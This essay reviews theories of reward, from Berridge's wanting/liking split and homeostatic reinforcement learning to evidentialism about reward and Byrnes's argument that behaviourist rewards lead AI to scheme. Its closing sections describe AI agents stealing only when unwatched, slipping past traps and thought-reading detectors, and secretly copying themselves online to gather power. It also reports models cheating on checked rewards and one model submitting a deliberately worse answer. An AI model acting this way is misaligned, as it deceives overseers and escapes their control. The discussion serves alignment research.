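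Kent Berridge distinguishes three things that the word "reward" often covers at once. *Learning* is the knowledge that the lever predicts salt. *Wanting*, also called incentive salience, is the pull that makes an animal approach something and work for it. *Liking* is the pleasure of getting it, which researchers judge in rats from reactions such as licking the paws. In this experiment, the rats' learning stayed the same while their wanting and liking both reversed, so the result separates learning from the other two but doesn't separate wanting from liking.

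The evidence for that second distinction comes from the brain. In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, Berridge and Terry Robinson (not the Mike Robinson of the salt experiment) attribute wanting to large, robust systems that include the chemical messenger dopamine, and liking to smaller, fragile systems that don't depend on dopamine. If the systems are separate, a drug can make an addict want it more and more without becoming any more pleasant.

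Research on salt appetite only partly supports this theory. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that dopamine neurons respond differently to salt depending on the rat's sodium balance, as the theory would suggest. But blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a region researchers often regard as central to wanting, had no effect on the rats' appetite for salt.

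Some earlier behavioural experiments conflict with this evidence. In them, salt-deficient rats didn't perform an action that had previously produced salt until they had tasted salt again while deficient. Robinson and Berridge think those rats relied on their memory of how good the result had been, whereas a distinctive cue can become attractive directly. This may be right, but it would mean that rats don't recalculate the value of everything they know about.

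### Reward as a return to balance

In Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, the reward itself depends on the body. Their model describes the body by a list of quantities $h_i$, such as temperature and blood sugar, each with a set point $h_i^*$. *Drive* measures how far the body is from its set points, and reward is the reduction in drive that an outcome $K$ brings about:

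$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m} \qquad\qquad r = D(H) - D(H+K)$$

The constants $n$ and $m$ control how steeply drive grows with distance. Let $n$ be 4 and $m$ be 2, so that drive is the distance squared when there is only one quantity. Suppose the set point for sodium is 10, and a bowl of salty broth adds 4 units of sodium and nothing else the body needs.

| Sodium before | Sodium after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
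|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 36 | 4 | 32 |
| 8 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 14 | 0 | 16 | −16 |

The same broth is rewarding in the first case but punishing in the last, where the body is already at its set point and the broth takes it past. A second need makes the broth less rewarding. If the animal in the first row is also 6 units short of energy, drinking the broth lowers its drive from about 50.9 to 36.2, a reward of only 14.7. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which hunger reduced animals' interest in sex.

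They prove that an animal which maximises discounted reward also minimises its discounted drive. If $D_0$ is the initial drive and the animal eventually reaches its set points, then

$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t D_{t+1}$$

The reward closely resembles the shaping bonus of Ng and colleagues, with $-D$ as the potential. If it had exactly that form, the total discounted reward would be $D_0$ whatever the animal did. Keramati and Gutkin leave out the discount factor in front of the later drive, which in effect penalises the animal for the drive that remains after each step. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the penalty is a tenth of that drive. The reward also prevents any gain from a loop like that of the robot that repeatedly took down its cup. An animal can't gain by starving itself to enjoy eating, because the loss comes first and the later gain is discounted.

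Animals can also learn to act before a need arises. When rats repeatedly received alcohol after a distinctive cue, their temperature dropped at first, but this drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the cue came without alcohol and their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's model reproduces this because preparing for the cold reduces the total deviation. They argue that the $\kappa$ model can't, since the rat's temperature is still normal when it notices the cue.

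### Taste as a success classifier

Digestion is slow, but food rewards an animal at once. Keramati and Gutkin therefore assume that the brain calculates reward from an estimate $\hat K$ of how the food will affect the body, based mainly on taste and smell. In a 1969 experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water into their mouths, but did not learn to peck one that delivered the same amount straight into their stomachs. Water quenched their thirst by either route, so the body's actual state determined when they stopped drinking, but learning depended on the taste or feel of water.

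Taste plays the same role as the classifier that watches the cup and the shelf. It signals, from limited evidence, whether something good for the body has arrived, and training depends on that signal. Saccharin produces a false positive because it tastes nutritious but contains no calories. Keramati and Gutkin explain overeating differently. They add a constant bonus $T$ to the reward for very tasty food, so eating remains rewarding after the body has had enough. In their simulations, the animal settles above its set point.

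### How well does this explain the salt result?

The simplest version of the model doesn't explain it. An animal that stores only the drive reductions it has experienced would have stored the salt lever as bad and needed to taste the salt again to change that.

Keramati and Gutkin also describe a version that learns which sensations follow each action and then calculates their value from the body's current state. If we extend it to levers that come out by themselves, it predicts the result quite well. A deficient rat sees the salt lever, expects salt, and calculates a positive reward because its sodium is now below the set point. The sugar lever's value needn't change, and the third lever predicts nothing. When the rat's sodium returns to normal, the same calculation makes the salt lever unattractive again.

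This version implies that a rat that can do the calculation for a lever should also be able to do it for an action that used to produce salt, but in some experiments rats couldn't. It also doesn't explain why the rats gnawed the lever, since gnawing wouldn't have brought them any salt even during training. Berridge's account explains this better because it allows the cue itself to become attractive. The 2009 paper describes a similar effect in which salt-deficient rats drank a bitter or sour liquid that had once accompanied salt but no longer contained any.

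Set points cause another difficulty. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020) points out that most foods remain appetising when an animal is close to its ideal state, whereas a pure drive-reduction model predicts that a large meal would be unpleasant. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that they have no account of rewards without a known set point, such as company or novelty. Researchers have since applied the approach to salt appetite in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023).

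### What evolution has to supply

In both accounts, the rat needs knowledge it couldn't have learned. It had never been short of sodium, so it had no chance to find out that salty things relieve the shortage. In 1970 the psychologist E. E. Krieckhaus called this ability "innate recognition". The rat learned that the lever predicts a salty taste, but evolution presumably supplied the connection between that taste and the hormones that signal a deficiency.

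This division of labour is easier for salt than for most things. Tongues have responded to sodium throughout rats' evolutionary history, so genes can connect that response to the systems that control appetite. Genes can't do the same for a lever, or for any concept an animal forms only after birth, because they don't specify which neurons will represent it.

Snakes are an intermediate case. A reader of *Emotions = Reward Functions*, a post about the origins of human values, raised the argument that evolution encodes attention to snakes, not fear of them. A crude detector in the visual system could respond to something long and winding by raising the heart rate and directing attention to it. The rest of the brain would then learn what tends to be there when this happens. A child whose father screams each time may learn to fear snakes, while one whose father calmly picks the snake up may learn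 to find them interesting. Readers also suggested that fear of heights might develop similarly, from a detector that responds to visual depth while the head is tilted down.

An innate snake detector of this kind only has to be right often enough to give the learning system useful examples, and the learned concept can then become more accurate than the detector. This is an attractive way round a problem in Hibbard's proposal, where a simple recogniser has to supervise a sophisticated learner. But it gives the designer, or evolution, less control over what the learner ends up wanting. The discussion presents this mechanism as a hypothesis and reports no experiment. The mechanism also can't fully explain the salt case, because attention alone wouldn't have determined whether the rats approached the lever or ran from it.

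### Reward as evidence of value

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx starts from a conflict between two jobs that we expect reward to do. It should be a simple, innate signal that can train a brain, and it should also be what the agent is ultimately trying to get. If the signal from sugar or sex does both jobs, then science and love are only means to more of that signal, and the best life would consist of pressing a button that produces it. If reward is instead the achievement of our goals, such as proving a theorem, we need to explain how we learned those goals in the first place. (Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, examines how learning shapes what counts as rewarding, including learning from other people.)

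In the talk *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) proposed that the mind tries to obtain a hidden quantity, which he calls *basic value*, and that reward signals are evidence about this quantity rather than the goal itself. He compared this to sight, where the pattern of light on the retina helps us estimate how far away a tree is, but the estimate is about the tree, not the retina.

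Suppose a man thinks it equally likely that an unfamiliar food has high or low basic value. He eats some and gets a pleasant signal that is four times as likely if the value is high than if it is low, so his confidence that it is high rises to 80 per cent. Now suppose a machine stimulates his brain to produce the same signal. If he knows about the machine, the signal is equally likely whether the food's value is high or low, and his confidence stays at 50 per cent. De Font-Reaulx therefore concludes that a rational agent of this kind wouldn't wirehead, because doing so would only produce misleading evidence. Other information can also change the agent's estimates, and De Font-Reaulx gives the example of wanting a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

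The proposal is close to Dewey's value learning, but de Font-Reaulx applies it to people and other animals. He also shows that an agent needn't use Bayes' theorem to learn the right values. Under standard assumptions, an ordinary learning algorithm that treats the signal as reward will arrive at them if the signal equals basic value on average. The algorithm fails if the signal is systematically misleading, for example if basic value lies in healthy eating and the signal responds to sugar.

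This second result weakens the claim about wireheading. The simple algorithm makes the same updates whether we call the signal evidence or reward, so it will learn to press the button if pressing produces a high signal. The protection against wireheading comes from the agent's knowledge of how the signal is produced. An agent that chooses its own evidence may also have the incentives that Armstrong and colleagues describe, unless its learning process is uninfluenceable.

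It is also hard to say what would make a signal misleading. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as whatever regulates motivation in proportion to its size, and leaves open whether anything in the world makes our estimates of it accurate. He imagines Kurt, who pursues holiness and whose behaviour we can explain even if nothing is holy. But a designer who wants to build an agent of this kind has to specify what the signals are evidence of, and evidentialism doesn't provide that.

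The rats' behaviour is consistent with evidentialism, since the value of salt may depend on the state of the body and the rats had their bad experiences with it in a different state. But evidentialism doesn't predict that they would approach the lever unless we add an innate expectation that salt is good for a body that lacks it.

### Rewards that depend on what the agent is thinking

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's reward systems, draws a different lesson from animals. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he calls a reward *behaviourist* if it depends only on the agent's outward actions and the state of the world. A success classifier based on the state of the shelf is behaviourist, as is a preference model that scores a language model's answer. The reward that Beigi and colleagues' Auditor adjusts is also behaviourist, because the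 Auditor uses the internals of the reward model, not those of the policy.

A non-behaviourist reward also depends on what happens inside the agent's mind. Some existing systems use curiosity as a reward of this kind, rewarding an agent for encountering what it didn't expect. Byrnes thinks human social and moral drives work this way too. A woman who returns a lost wallet may feel proud even though nobody saw her do it, and her pride depends on how she thinks about her action.

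Byrnes argues that behaviourist rewards will eventually produce AI systems that *scheme*, meaning they pretend to cooperate while looking for opportunities to do something terrible. A behaviourist penalty for stealing is in practice a penalty for getting caught. Suppose an agent has 100 opportunities to steal and its overseers watch 95 of them. Its reward is 1 for each unnoticed theft and −10 for each theft the overseers see. Its total is 0 if it never steals, −945 if it always steals, and 5 if it steals only when nobody is watching. Stealing has a positive expected reward whenever the chance of getting caught is below 1 in 11. A penalty of 1,000 would lower that threshold to about 1 in 1,000, but an agent that could reliably tell when nobody was watching would still steal.

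Byrnes thinks deliberate traps don't solve the problem. He compares the agent to a prisoner who has been caught and punished several times for trying to escape. If a riot leaves the prison without guards and a bus is waiting outside, the prisoner will try again. Punishment taught him which attempts fail, but he still wants to be free as much as before. Byrnes expects a capable agent to learn from traps in the same way. He also doubts that the agent would settle on "follow the rules" just because it is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice". A game-playing system can learn that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad except when the ghost is blue, and an exception for going unnoticed is no more complicated.

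The terrible thing Byrnes has in mind is an AI system that secretly copies itself onto the internet, where the copy gathers money and power. Such a copy would be useful for almost any goal. For example, an agent that only wants to write an excellent scientific paper could use it to buy computing power and hire ghostwriters. Byrnes doesn't assume that the agent wants reward for its own sake, a desire that Turner doubts ordinary training produces.

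The step from small, unnoticed offences to a desire for world domination is the least certain part of the argument. Byrnes compares it to a child who enjoys climbing trees and comes to want to go into space. That may happen, but many children climb trees without wanting to go into space. The agents that learned to run right or to follow a colour suggest that it is hard to predict how a learned motive will generalise, which counts against confidence that this step would or would not happen.

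Byrnes's argument mainly concerns *brain-like AGI*, a form of AI that nobody has invented yet. It would invent technologies and run complex projects using methods similar to the brain's, with a learned model of the world to make plans and a learned critic to judge them. Such a system could predict that an escape would work without having tried one. A language model trained lightly on human preferences gets most of its abilities from predicting text, and Byrnes doesn't expect that training to produce an agent that plots coups.

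He thinks the argument would apply equally to future language models if their abilities came overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning. Models trained with automatically checked rewards, such as programming tests, already lie and cheat more than he would like. He suggests that the damage has been limited because their tasks are fairly short, so a plan that takes a year to work earns no reward in training. Claude Mythos Preview handed in a worse answer because a perfect one might look suspicious. This resembles what he predicts, but a single case can't establish that a model schemes. One reader asked how the argument fits with inoculation prompting, in which a model learns to cheat mainly when told to, even though its reward is behaviourist.

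One reader raised another objection that also applies to brain-like systems, arguing that sneaky behaviour should develop only if it pays off within the period that training rewards, and that this period is currently short. Byrnes replied that human plans have no such limit, and mentioned his ten-year-old son's 30-year career plan. This reply is reasonable, but it relies heavily on the agent resembling a human.

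The same reader objected that overseers needn't be perfect, only good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit their mistakes. In the example with 100 opportunities, an agent that couldn't tell which five were unwatched would do best never to steal. Byrnes answered that he was arguing only about what the agent would want to do if it were sure of getting away with it, and granted that AI assistants might keep it from going too far. That concession matters a lot in practice, but a designer who relies on it must keep the overseers ahead of the agent indefinitely.

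Another reader pointed out that the same reasoning also applies to rewards that depend on thoughts. Suppose a detector reads the robot's internal activations and takes away reward whenever the robot thinks about hiding the cup from the camera. Training would favour ways of hiding the cup that involve thoughts the detector misses. Byrnes partly agreed, and said that curiosity, a non-behaviourist reward, makes the problem harder. He also acknowledged that he hadn't explained in detail how his argument breaks down for non-behaviourist rewards, or why it does so in most people.
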